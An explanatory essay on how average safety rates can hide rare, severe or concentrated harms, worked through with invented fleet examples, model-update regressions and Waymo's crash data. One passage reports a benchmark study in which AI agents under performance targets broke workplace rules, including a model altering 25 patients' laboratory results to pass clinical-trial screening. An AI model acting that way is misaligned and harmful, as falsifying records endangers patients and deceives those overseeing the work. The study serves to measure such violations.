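# How average safety metrics can hide rare or concentrated harms from AI systems

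## What an average safety rate measures

An average safety rate is the harm that occurs while people use a system, divided by the amount of use. It might be injuries per million miles for cars, or harmful replies per thousand messages for a chatbot. Companies, regulators and journalists use such rates to judge whether an AI system is safe. They generally take a falling rate as good news, and it usually is. But one rate covers every road or every user, so a falling rate can hide an increase in harm to some people or in the likelihood of a rare kind of accident.

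### Harm, loss and exposure

To add up harms as different as a bruise and a death, an analyst must first assign each a number, called a *loss*, that is higher for worse outcomes. The simplest scheme gives every injured person a loss of 1 and everyone else 0. The rate of injuries per million miles uses this scheme, so it counts a sprained wrist the same as a broken spine. To distinguish them, an analyst can give the broken spine a higher loss or keep a separate rate for serious injuries.

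The choice of which harms to count matters because more severe harms tend to be rarer. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock give 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. A rate that combines the two is almost entirely a rate of injuries that people survived, and it could improve a great deal with no change in deaths. In *RAVE checklist*, a set of recommendations for studies of driverless-car crashes, Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025) warn against assuming that a given percentage cut in minor crashes implies the same cut in severe ones, since the two have partly different causes.

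The usual way to combine frequency and severity is to multiply them. The *expected value* of a loss is the sum of all the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies comes to 0.001 expected deaths, and so does a 1 in 50,000 chance that fifty people die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), expected value is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines, and this usage entered risk analysis with a 1975 American study of reactor safety. The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but doesn't specify how to combine them.

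Estimating the probability of a harm requires knowing how many chances there were for it to happen. This quantity is the *exposure*, measured in miles, trips, messages or users, depending on the system. Total harm divided by total exposure gives the average rate, which estimates the expected loss per unit of exposure.

A count of failures means very little without a measure of how much the system was used. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, explains on its safety page that a growing fleet has more collisions even if each mile is getting safer. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, extend the point to deployed AI generally, since a model with more users can have more failures without being less reliable.

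A rate also has to divide harms by the exposure that produced them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million miles for self-driving cars, but it divides incidents from several jurisdictions by 23.4 million miles driven in California alone. The paper urges caution in comparing that figure with the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. Its incidents include near misses and software anomalies, which no human driver would report to the police.

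Whether a safety rate is good depends on the *benchmark*, the rate it is compared with. For driverless cars, this is most often the rate for human drivers on the same streets, which varies widely by city. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reports Waymo research that found human drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston. The national average overstates Boston's risk threefold, so a driverless fleet there could be twice as deadly as local drivers and still have a lower fatal crash rate than the national average.

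A safety rate also depends on its units. American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. An operator counts its own crashed vehicles, and Waymo points out that comparing that count with the first figure makes the fleet look far more dangerous than it is. Scanlon and colleagues also argue for reporting harms per mile rather than miles per harm. Going from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash looks like the same gain as going from 250,000 to 500,000, but the first change removes a quarter of the crashes and the second removes half.

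### An average of parts

Exposure nearly always comes in parts that differ in danger: city and country roads, day and night, adults and teenagers. Let p_g be the share of exposure in part g, and r_g the rate there. The average rate R is then

R = Σ p_g r_g

where Σ means "add up over all the parts". This is arithmetic and needs no assumptions. Each part's rate counts in proportion to the share of use that takes place there.

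Take a fleet of cars that drives 100 million miles a year, 95 million of them on ordinary roads and 5 million in school zones. (The numbers are invented, to keep the sums easy.) The operator replaces the old driving system with a new one, and the year's injuries change like this:

| | Miles (millions) | Old rate per million miles | Old injuries | New rate per million miles | New injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
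| Ordinary roads | 95 | 10 | 950 | 4 | 380 |
| School zones | 5 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| Whole fleet | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.8 | 480 |

Under the new system, R = 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 3.8 + 1.0 = 4.8. The average has fallen by 52% even though the school-zone rate has doubled, because ordinary roads have much more weight in the average. One extra injury per million miles would raise the average by 0.95 on ordinary roads but by only 0.05 in school zones.

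Without the mileage, an investigator would know only that the school zones' share of injuries had risen from 5% to 21%, which would suggest but not prove that they had become more dangerous. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares automated driving systems with human drivers, points out that a type of crash whose rate falls by a larger percentage than the total also shrinks as a share of crashes. Conversely, a type whose rate falls by a smaller percentage grows as a share. If the school-zone rate had dropped from 10 to 8, school zones would have become safer, but their share of injuries would still have risen to nearly 10% (40 out of 420).

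The same formula applies to benchmarks. In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), all at Waymo, divided three American counties into cells of just over a square kilometre and calculated the human crash rate in each. They then averaged these rates, weighting each cell by its share of Waymo's miles instead of its share of human drivers' miles. The human crash rate in each cell stayed the same, but the San Francisco benchmark rose by 10% to 47%, depending on the severity of the crash, because Waymo's taxis do a larger share of their driving in places where people crash more.

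### The case for the average

The average is still a useful measure. If a city had to choose between the two systems in the table and could learn only one number about each, it should ask for the average.

Multiplying the average injury rate by the miles driven gives the total number of people injured, which is 480 a year, compared with 1,000 under the old system. Anyone who prefers the old system has to justify another 520 injuries a year. The average also counts each injured person once, wherever the injury happens. School zones have a small weight for this reason, not because injuries to children count for less.

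The economist John Harsanyi made a moral argument for this kind of counting, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He imagined people choosing how to arrange a society before they know their own place in it, each with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone. He argued that they would pick the arrangement with the best expected outcome, so they would choose the new fleet, which roughly halves their chance of injury. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a similar choice in which nobody knows the chances. He concluded that people would make the worst position as good as possible, so they would look first at the risk in the school zones. Real people, such as a family living beside a school, also know something about their place, so they don't face the equal chances Harsanyi assumed.

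Even critics of averages accept that they have some uses. In *The Average Patient Fallacy*, Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025) criticise the practice of training medical AI for the typical patient, but they acknowledge that vaccination programmes rightly target common pathogens and that emergency triage must handle large numbers of typical cases quickly.

The average also has a large practical advantage in its data requirements. Kalra and Paddock calculate how many failures an observer must see to estimate a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence. By chance alone, a count of x events varies by about √x, so the relative margin of error is 1.96/√x, where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Setting the margin to 0.2 gives x = (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 events.

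The new fleet injures 4.8 people per million miles. If each injury is a separate event, estimating the fleet's average rate precisely takes 96 injuries, or 20 million miles, which the fleet drives in about ten weeks. Estimating the school-zone rate equally well takes 96 school-zone injuries, or 4.8 million school-zone miles, which takes the fleet fifty weeks. If those school zones are divided equally among ten cities, estimating each city's rate takes nearly ten years. Even the average death rate would take this fleet 88 years to estimate, since Kalra and Paddock put the requirement at 8.8 billion miles for a fleet with the human death rate.

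Finally, the average is hard to cherry-pick. It has one numerator and one denominator, and a company cannot quietly leave a city with a bad record out of either without changing what the average is supposed to measure. By contrast, a fleet that drives in ten cities, on two kinds of road, by day and by night, has forty separate rates, and a press officer or a hostile critic can probably find one that happens to suit their case. Scanlon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to justify which subsets they report and which they leave out. The average can still be skewed by the choice of benchmark and the kind of harm counted, but it involves fewer choices than a set of subset rates.

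### Rare harm and concentrated harm

Complaints about averages often fail to distinguish two kinds of harm that need different remedies. *Rare harm* occurs in a very small share of exposure, regardless of who suffers it. *Concentrated harm* occurs mostly in one group of people or one kind of situation, and may be quite common there.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples, meant as criticisms of expected value, that show the difference between rare and concentrated harm. In one, the choice is between a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so expected value favours the second option. It doesn't allow for a preference to accept a slightly worse average to avoid a disaster. If the fifty could be anybody, the harm is rare but not concentrated.

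The other choice is between exposing one person to a 0.9 chance of being killed and exposing each of a hundred people to a 0.01 chance. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so minimizing expected deaths means exposing the one person. The harm then falls entirely on one person, but it is not rare, because it has a 0.9 chance of happening.

Azhir and colleagues describe a healthy 23-year-old who took the antibiotic Bactrim for acne and went into severe respiratory failure, an exceedingly rare reaction. The hospital's AI early-warning system never issued an alert. Its training cases came largely from sepsis, pneumonia and trauma, and it relied heavily on signs such as positive cultures, while this patient's blood cultures were sterile. Such misses are rare, because the reaction is rare, and concentrated among patients whose illness has an unusual cause. One case cannot establish how often the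 system fails these patients, but Azhir and colleagues propose a plausible mechanism. Training to minimise average loss weights each kind of case by its frequency, so very rare kinds have very little influence on what the system learns.

In the invented fleet, all of the added harm occurs in school zones. These injuries are rare per mile, as all road injuries are, but a hundred a year is plenty to measure if someone counts them separately.

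One alternative to the average is a *disaggregated rate*, which covers a single group or kind of situation, so the school zones' 20 is reported separately from the ordinary roads' 4. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over only the worst cases, such as the worst 1%, regardless of whom they affect. *Scenario-based testing* puts a system through chosen situations, however rarely they occur in use. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a version that weights safety-critical moments differently from everyday driving.

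## How an average can improve while some harms get worse

To choose an alternative to the average, an investigator needs to know why the average fell. It can fall because a large part of the system's use became safer while a small part became more dangerous, or because people shifted to using the system in safer conditions. If the metric counts all harms equally, it can also fall because minor harms became rarer while severe ones became more common. Even in a group whose rate improved, some people may be worse off.

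Arithmetic can separate changes in rates from changes in shares. Let p_g and r_g be a part's old share of exposure and old rate, as before, and let p′_g and r′_g be the new ones. The change in the average is then

R′ − R = Σ p_g (r′_g − r_g) + Σ (p′_g − p_g) r′_g

The left sum is the change the new rates would have caused if the shares had stayed the same. The right sum is the change due to the *mix shift*, the movement of exposure between easier and harder conditions.

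### Small parts

In the invented fleet, school zones had 5% of the miles both before and after the new driving system arrived, so there was no mix shift. The average changed only because the injury rates changed: 0.95 × (4 − 10) + 0.05 × (20 − 10) = −5.7 + 0.5 = −5.2 injuries per million miles. The improvement on ordinary roads moved the average more than eleven times as much as the deterioration in school zones did.

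The average would have improved as long as the injury rate in school zones stayed below 124 per million miles, over twelve times the old rate. This break-even rate is the value of x that solves 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × x = 10. Just below it, school zones would have almost 620 injuries a year instead of 50, and the operator could still truthfully announce that its cars injured fewer people per mile than before.

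In general, if a part has share p of the exposure, each one-point fall in the rate everywhere else offsets a rise of (1 − p)/p points in that part. That rise is 19 points for a part with 5% of the exposure, 99 for a part with 1%, and only 1 for a part with half. If school zones had made up half the fleet's miles, the break-even rate would therefore have been 16.

Developers can make such a trade without intending to. Azhir and colleagues derive the inverse ratio, p/(1 − p), as an upper limit on how strongly rare cases influence a model's training compared with common ones. For a kind of case that makes up 1% of the data, the limit is 1/99. It assumes that a single rare case has no more influence than a single common one, which may be wrong if the model makes larger errors on rare cases. Still, a developer who trains for the average and checks only the average has little protection against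 rare harms getting worse as the average improves.

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small open language models to avoid gender bias, then tested them on multiple-choice questions about nine characteristics, including age, religion and physical appearance. Half the questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the right choice is some version of "unknown", and a model that names a person does so without evidence. On these ambiguous questions, average accuracy rose by 2.81%, 3.68% and 2.93% in the three models, but accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three. One model also got worse on sexual orientation and disability.

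The drop in accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance showed up only when the researchers split the scores by both characteristic and type of question. When they scored each characteristic separately but pooled the ambiguous questions with those that contain the answer, accuracy rose in every model for every characteristic, including physical appearance, because the gain on the clear questions outweighed the loss on the ambiguous ones. The training and test questions had similar formats, so the result may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

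Paraschou and colleagues liken their result to Simpson's paradox, a term for more than one kind of conflict between a total and its parts. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) separates cases in which the parts disagree from cases in which all the parts agree but the total shows the opposite. The bias results are the first kind, because some scores rose and others fell while the mix of questions stayed the same. The average can improve while every part gets worse only if the mix changes.

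### A shift towards safer conditions

Suppose another invented fleet drives half its miles in cities and half on highways, and then moves most of its driving to highways:

| | Old miles (millions) | Old rate per million miles | Old injuries | New miles (millions) | New rate per million miles | New injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 50 | 10 | 500 | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| Highway | 50 | 2 | 100 | 90 | 3 | 270 |
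| Whole fleet | 100 | 6 | 600 | 100 | 3.9 | 390 |

The cars have become more dangerous in the city and on the highway, yet the average injury rate has fallen by 35%. The higher rates added 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 injuries per million miles to the average. But 40% of the miles moved from the city, where the rate is now 12, to the highway, where it is now 3, and this lowered the average by 0.4 × (12 − 3) = 3.6. The net change is −2.1.

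The exact split depends on a convention. If an analyst applies the new shares to the change in rates and the old rates to the change in shares, the change in rates contributes +1.1 and the change in shares contributes −3.2. The total is the same, and either way, driving got worse while the average improved.

The British statistician Edward Simpson described this effect in 1951. According to *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025), he did not consider it a paradox, and the name "Simpson's paradox" dates from the 1970s. A drawing shows why there is no contradiction. Highway and city driving can each be drawn as a line that runs across the page for its miles and up for its injuries, so its slope is the injury rate. Each new line is steeper than the old line for the same type of driving. But the shallower highway line now runs nine times as far across the page as the city line, so the two lines placed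 end to end climb less than before.

A shift in the mix can also mislead without reversing any trend. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) lists two milder variants. In Yule's association paradox, the total shows a relationship that is absent from every part. If the fleet's rates had stayed at 10 and 2, the shift toward highway driving would by itself have cut the average from 6 to 2.8, and the operator could have reported a 53% improvement in a driving system that had not changed. In the amalgamation paradox, the total shows a stronger or weaker relationship than any part does. If both rates had fallen by 10%, the cars would have been safer, but the average would have fallen by 58%, greatly overstating the improvement.

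The usual correction is to calculate the new average with the old shares. For this fleet that gives 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 3 = 7.5, a 25% increase. Waymo's researchers made a similar adjustment when they weighted human crash rates by where the company's taxis drive. Crash rates for driver-assistance systems also need correcting, since people use those systems disproportionately on highways. The correction requires a rate for each part, so an outsider who has only the published average cannot make it.

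The uncorrected average is misleading for some questions but not others. The fleet injured 210 fewer people. If its trips moved from city streets to a new bypass, those injuries were avoided, and a city official who wants to know how many people the cars hurt should use the uncorrected figure. If the operator dropped its city customers, who now drive themselves, some of the harm still happens but is no longer counted in the fleet's statistics. In either case, the 35% fall does not show that the driving system improved.

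### Fewer harms, but graver ones

An average can also mislead when there is only one kind of road and one kind of user. Suppose a self-driving fleet causes 990 minor injuries and 10 severe ones in a year. After an update, it causes 470 minor injuries and 20 severe ones over the same mileage. Total injuries have fallen by 51%, from 1,000 to 490, but severe injuries have doubled.

If an analyst gives a minor injury a loss of 1 and a severe injury a loss of 100, the total loss rises from 1,990 to 2,470. If w is the loss for a severe injury, the two years are equally bad when 990 + 10w = 470 + 20w, which gives w = 52. Anyone who thinks a severe injury is more than 52 times as bad as a minor one should prefer the old system. People can reasonably disagree about the value of w, but using a plain count of injuries means assuming from the start that it is 1.

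*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) measured both the frequency and severity of rule violations by AI agents. The researchers gave agents 40 workplace tasks, each with a performance target that put pressure on the agent to break a rule. In one, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model altered the laboratory results of the other 25 patients in the database so that they would pass the screening. A panel of AI judges scored each run from 0 to 5 for severity, and runs that scored at least 3 counted as misaligned.

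The share of misaligned runs and the mean severity across all runs sometimes rank models differently. Llama 4 Maverick had a lower share of misaligned runs than GPT-5.5 (16.2% compared with 21.2%) but a higher mean severity (1.68 compared with 0.71). Even if all 12 of Llama's misaligned runs had scored 5, they would have contributed only 0.81 to its mean. The rest must come from runs below the misalignment threshold, which are counted as harmless when calculating the share.

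Li and colleagues also compared nine models with their predecessors and found no pair in which violations became rarer but more severe on average. The newer Kimi K2 and the newer small Qwen model showed the opposite pattern, with slightly more misaligned runs and slightly lower mean severity, though the changes in frequency were within sampling error. For another model, GLM, mean severity fell from 1.96 to 0.92, while the fall in misaligned runs from 30.4% to 25.0% could have been chance, so the count understated the improvement. The comparison could miss a shift toward rarer but more severe violations because its severity scale stops at 5, where a catastrophe scores no higher than a serious violation.

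### People who end up worse off

Even when the metric weighs harms sensibly, the mix is steady and the rate has fallen in every group checked, some people may do worse under the new system than they would have under the old one. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls their share of the population the *fraction negatively affected* (FNA). For a harm that either happens or doesn't, the FNA is the proportion of people who would be fine under the old system but harmed under the new one. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) notes that medical statisticians also call it the treatment harm rate.

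No experiment can measure this fraction directly, because nobody can live through the same period twice, once with each system. A randomised trial gives the harm rate among people with the old system, h, and among similar people with the new one, h′. It does not show which people in one group would have fared differently in the other. The two rates do set limits:

max(0, h′ − h) ≤ FNA ≤ min(1 − h, h′)

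The upper limit holds because the newly harmed belong both to the group harmed under the new system and to the group that would have been fine under the old one, so they cannot outnumber either group. The lower limit holds because, if the overall rate of harm rises, the share of people newly harmed must be at least as large as the increase.

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users come to harm with the old version and 6% with the new one. The FNA is then at least max(0, 0.06 − 0.10) = 0 and at most min(0.90, 0.06) = 6%. These are the two extremes for every 100 users:

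| | Lowest possible FNA | Highest possible FNA |
|---|---|---|
| Harm under both versions | 6 | 0 |
| Harm under the old version only | 4 | 10 |
| Harm under the new version only | 0 | 6 |
| No harm under either | 90 | 84 |

Both columns produce the same averages. In one, the update prevents harm to four people and causes no new harm. In the other, it prevents harm to ten people but harms six who would have been unharmed without it.

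Kallus argues that the difference matters for fairness and for a company's reputation, and that even a change with no average effect isn't harmless if it leaves many people worse off. One objection is that six people are harmed in either case, and it isn't clear why it should matter whether they are the same six. This objection is strongest when harm is random. If each version harms people by chance, independently of the other, the FNA is 0.90 × 0.06 = 5.4%, close to the maximum, even though the update has reduced everyone's risk from 10% to 6%. A high FNA is more troubling when it results from a lasting characteristic, such as an illness or an accent, because the new version then predictably fails people whom the old one served well.

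Information about users can narrow the limits on how many of them are worse off. Suppose half of the chatbot's users are under 25, and their harm rate has risen from 6% to 8% while the rate among older users has fallen from 14% to 4%. The overall rate still falls from 10% to 6%, but at least 2% of the younger users, and so at least 1% of all users, must be worse off. The upper limit is still 6% of all users.

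Kallus applied this method to data from an experiment with job counselling in France. Switching from privately run to publicly run counselling would slightly raise the average chance of finding work within six months. The averages alone did not rule out the possibility that the switch would harm nobody. Once Kallus took the jobseekers' characteristics into account, the lower limit on the share of people harmed rose above zero. The switch must therefore leave some people unemployed who would have found work under the private programme, though the method does not identify them.

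Separate averages for groups can still hide some harms, because gains and losses can cancel within a group as they can in the whole population. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Path-specific harm decomposition* and cite a lung cancer trial in which adding the drug pembrolizumab to chemotherapy improved survival. Severe side effects occurred in 67.2% of patients who received the drug and 65.8% of those who received a placebo with their chemotherapy. Leaving sampling error aside, the limits above imply that the drug gave between 1.4% and 34.2% of patients a severe side effect they would otherwise have avoided. The 1.4-point difference between the averages is the lowest value in that range.

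### New errors in updated models

Researchers can avoid this problem with software because they can give the same test question to the old and new versions of a model. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines a *negative flip* as a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong, and the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that are negative flips. This rate is the fraction negatively affected, measured over test cases instead of people.

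Models of equal accuracy can fail on different cases. Two copies of an image classifier, ResNet-152, trained from different random starting points, were each right on 78.3% of images but disagreed on 10.4%. If each copy was right on half of those disagreements, replacing one with the other causes new errors on 5.2% of images and corrects as many. Given the accuracy figures alone, the share of images with new errors, called the negative flip rate, could have been anywhere from zero to 21.7%. If the two copies' errors had been unrelated, it would have been about 17%, so the copies mostly failed on the same images. Even an upgrade from the much weaker AlexNet to ResNet-152 produced new errors on 3% of images.

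*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate, which gives the share of the new model's errors that the update introduced. For the two copies of ResNet-152, this share is 5.2/21.7, or 24%.

Language models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their tests included MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. These are some of the results:

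| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Old correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | GSM8K | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | GSM8K | +4.8 | 85 of 1,047 (8.1%) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | MATH | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

The percentages in the last column look high partly because Sheng and Lu divide by the cases the old model got right, not by all cases. Qwen's 365 new errors on MMLU-Pro are 12.2% of the 3,000 questions in the test. Its score still rose by 2.1 points, or about 63 questions, because the new model corrected roughly 428 old errors. In one of the new errors, Qwen 3 named the howler monkey as the loudest animal on Earth. Qwen 2.5 had chosen the blue whale, which the test counts as correct.

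Some of these flips are luck, because a model that guesses at a hard multiple-choice question will sometimes be right, and its successor may guess differently without being any worse. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested each version ten times on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions and counted only changes too large to be explained by variation between runs. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% of questions reliably better and 12.7% reliably worse. From Llama 3 to 3.1, it rose by 1.6 points, with 11.0% better and 10.3% worse. Of the 329 questions on which Llama's answer switched between right and wrong in a single-run comparison, 83 showed no reliable change over ten runs.

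By Cacioli's permutation test, the number of questions on which Qwen got worse was no higher than chance could produce, and Llama's number exceeded chance only on the higher of the paper's two counts. The results by subject are more informative, because chance should affect all subjects alike. Each subject had 500 questions, so the mix of subjects was fixed. Both models improved in economics and psychology, but Llama improved in law and got worse in physics, while Qwen did the opposite. A law firm that upgraded Qwen because its average had improved would have got a worse model for its purposes.

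Commercial models have the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared human grades of how well a passage answers a search query with grades from successive models. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the human graders more often than version 3.1 did, but 5.7% of judgments went from right to wrong. Some updates lowered the average itself. With one set of instructions, exact agreement fell from 55.8% for GPT-4o mini to 35.6% for GPT-5 mini.

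Developers can reduce negative flips with little loss of accuracy. Yan, Xiong and colleagues trained a new image model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images the old one got right. The share of images that only the new model got wrong fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose only slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. It is harder to predict which cases will flip once a model is in use. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three updates they tested, because the old model got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right.

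All of these studies count wrong answers, which don't always cause harm. But they show that an update can introduce many new failures even when the average improves, and that a developer who keeps the old version can find those failures by running both versions on the same cases.

### When an average leaves no room to hide

If each part's share of the total stays fixed and no part's rate rises, the average cannot be masking an increase in any of those parts. Fixed shares also rule out a full Simpson reversal, in which the average falls while every rate in it rises. An operator whose mix of roads has not changed can therefore show that no such reversal occurred across road types by publishing its mileage on each type, without releasing any crash rates.

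However the shares change, the average cannot fall below the lowest rate among the parts. In the city and highway example, the old average was 6. If the highway rate had risen above 6 and was still lower than the city rate, the new average would have been above 6 for any mix of the two.

The size of a part also matters, because the average limits the rate more tightly in a large part than in a small one. A part contributes its share times its rate to the average, and no other part can contribute less than zero, so a part with share p′_g can have a rate of at most R′/p′_g. For the fleet with the school zones, the new average of 4.8 limits the rate on ordinary roads to 4.8/0.95, or about 5.1. A reader who knows that the old rate there was 10 can conclude that ordinary roads became safer without seeing the new rate. If that rate had instead risen above 10.5, the average would have gone up even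 if every school-zone injury had disappeared.

By the same calculation, the school-zone rate could be as high as 4.8/0.05, or 96 injuries per million miles. To prove from the average alone that school zones had not become more dangerous, the operator would have to bring the average below 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 injuries per million miles, a 95% reduction.

A low average also limits how many people an update can harm, since the fraction newly harmed cannot exceed the harm rate after the update. If the updated chatbot harms one user in 100,000, the update could still have newly harmed up to 10,000 of a billion users.

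## Safer than a human driver on average

Operators of driverless cars usually defend them by saying that, on average, they do less harm per mile than human drivers. This claim is hard to establish. In San Francisco, one study found that Waymo's cars had 35% fewer crashes than human drivers, while Waymo's own data show 90% fewer. Most of the gap comes from reasonable differences in method.

### Positive risk balance

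In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry gave the comparison with human drivers a formal role. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that the commission's rule 2 allows automated driving systems to be licensed only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this a positive balance of risks, and under its rule 3, risks that technology cannot remove are acceptable as long as the balance is positive. The German car industry in particular has since treated *positive risk balance* as its guide to acceptable safety.

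The requirement can be written as R < B, where R is the system's average rate of harm and B is the benchmark, the rate for human drivers over comparable miles. The inequality places no limit on any single group's risk. It also sets no minimum margin, so a system that caused 1% less harm than human drivers would pass. And because the system only has to "promise" a reduction, a regulator may have to decide before anyone has measured R.

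In a 2017 report for RAND, an American research institute, Kalra and Groves made the best-known case for releasing self-driving cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. They compared this with waiting years for much safer cars, and found that early release could prevent more harm. Koopman and Widen credit the report with popularising the idea that a 10% improvement is enough to justify deployment.

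Invented numbers can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year, and driverless cars could take over a tenth of all driving, which accounts for 4,000 of those deaths. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save 400 lives a year. If cars that are 90% safer will arrive in ten years whether or not the earlier ones are released, releasing the earlier ones now would save 4,000 more lives than waiting.

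The argument assumes that releasing the early cars would not change when the better cars arrive. The better cars would save 3,600 lives a year, 3,200 more than the early ones. If crashes by the early cars turned the public against the technology and delayed the better cars by fifteen months, the delay would cancel the early cars' ten years of savings. If experience on the road instead brought the better cars forward by two years, early release would save another 6,400 lives. Koopman and Widen think a backlash is a serious danger. They cite research by Liu and colleagues (2018), which found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement.

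### Waymo's record

Waymo's fleet offers the best public test of positive risk balance, since other American operators don't publish their driverless mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The latest figures, which Waymo published on 24 September 2026, compare the cars' crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo gives the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, from which the other counts follow:

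| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

By these measures the cars are between five and twenty times as safe as human drivers, far beyond the 10% margin.

Waymo's reported reductions have barely changed as its mileage has grown. At 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes. At 220 million, it reported 94% and 82%. The figures are stable partly because they are cumulative. The second quarter of 2026 contributed only about a fifth of the total miles, so an injury rate two-thirds higher than before in that quarter would have lowered the overall reduction only from 82% to about 80%. Waymo pools all its software versions because smaller samples give less certain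 results. This is a fair reason, but the pooled figures describe the fleet's history better than its current software.

The average also combines types of crash with very different results:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
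| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Secondary crash, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Intersections account for almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided. Front-to-rear crashes fell much less, and make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of human drivers'. Among crashes that set off an airbag, front-to-rear crashes fell by 41%. Head-on crashes (9, against 13 expected) and secondary crashes (19, against 30 expected) showed no statistically significant difference.

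Other drivers cause most of the front-to-rear crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a traffic light. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, so the reduction in these crashes should be smaller.

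A robotaxi could still cause such crashes by braking unexpectedly, and the review found a couple of possible cases. If this happened often, other drivers would run into Waymos more often per mile than they run into each other. The available estimate is 40% fewer such crashes per mile for Waymos, although the difference could be due to chance.

Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not equipped to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerved round it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The truck's two passengers complained of back pain. Waymo excludes such crashes to keep the comparison consistent, because the human benchmark relies on police records, which don't list untouched vehicles.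 But the exclusion favours robotaxis if they stop in dangerous places more often than people do. Only 2 of the 78 crashes were of this kind, too few to change the overall result.

Positive risk balance concerns total harm, so it depends on the amount of driving as well as the rate of harm per mile. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, a fleet would have to drive more than five and a half miles for each human-driven mile it replaced to increase the total number of injury crashes. That is unlikely when a robotaxi replaces a private car or a taxi. But when it replaces a train journey, or provides a trip that would not otherwise have been made, it adds driving without removing any.

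### A second count of the same cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) starts with 1,692 federal reports of crashes involving automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. The researchers removed the many duplicates, along with reports of events such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, which left 736 crashes.

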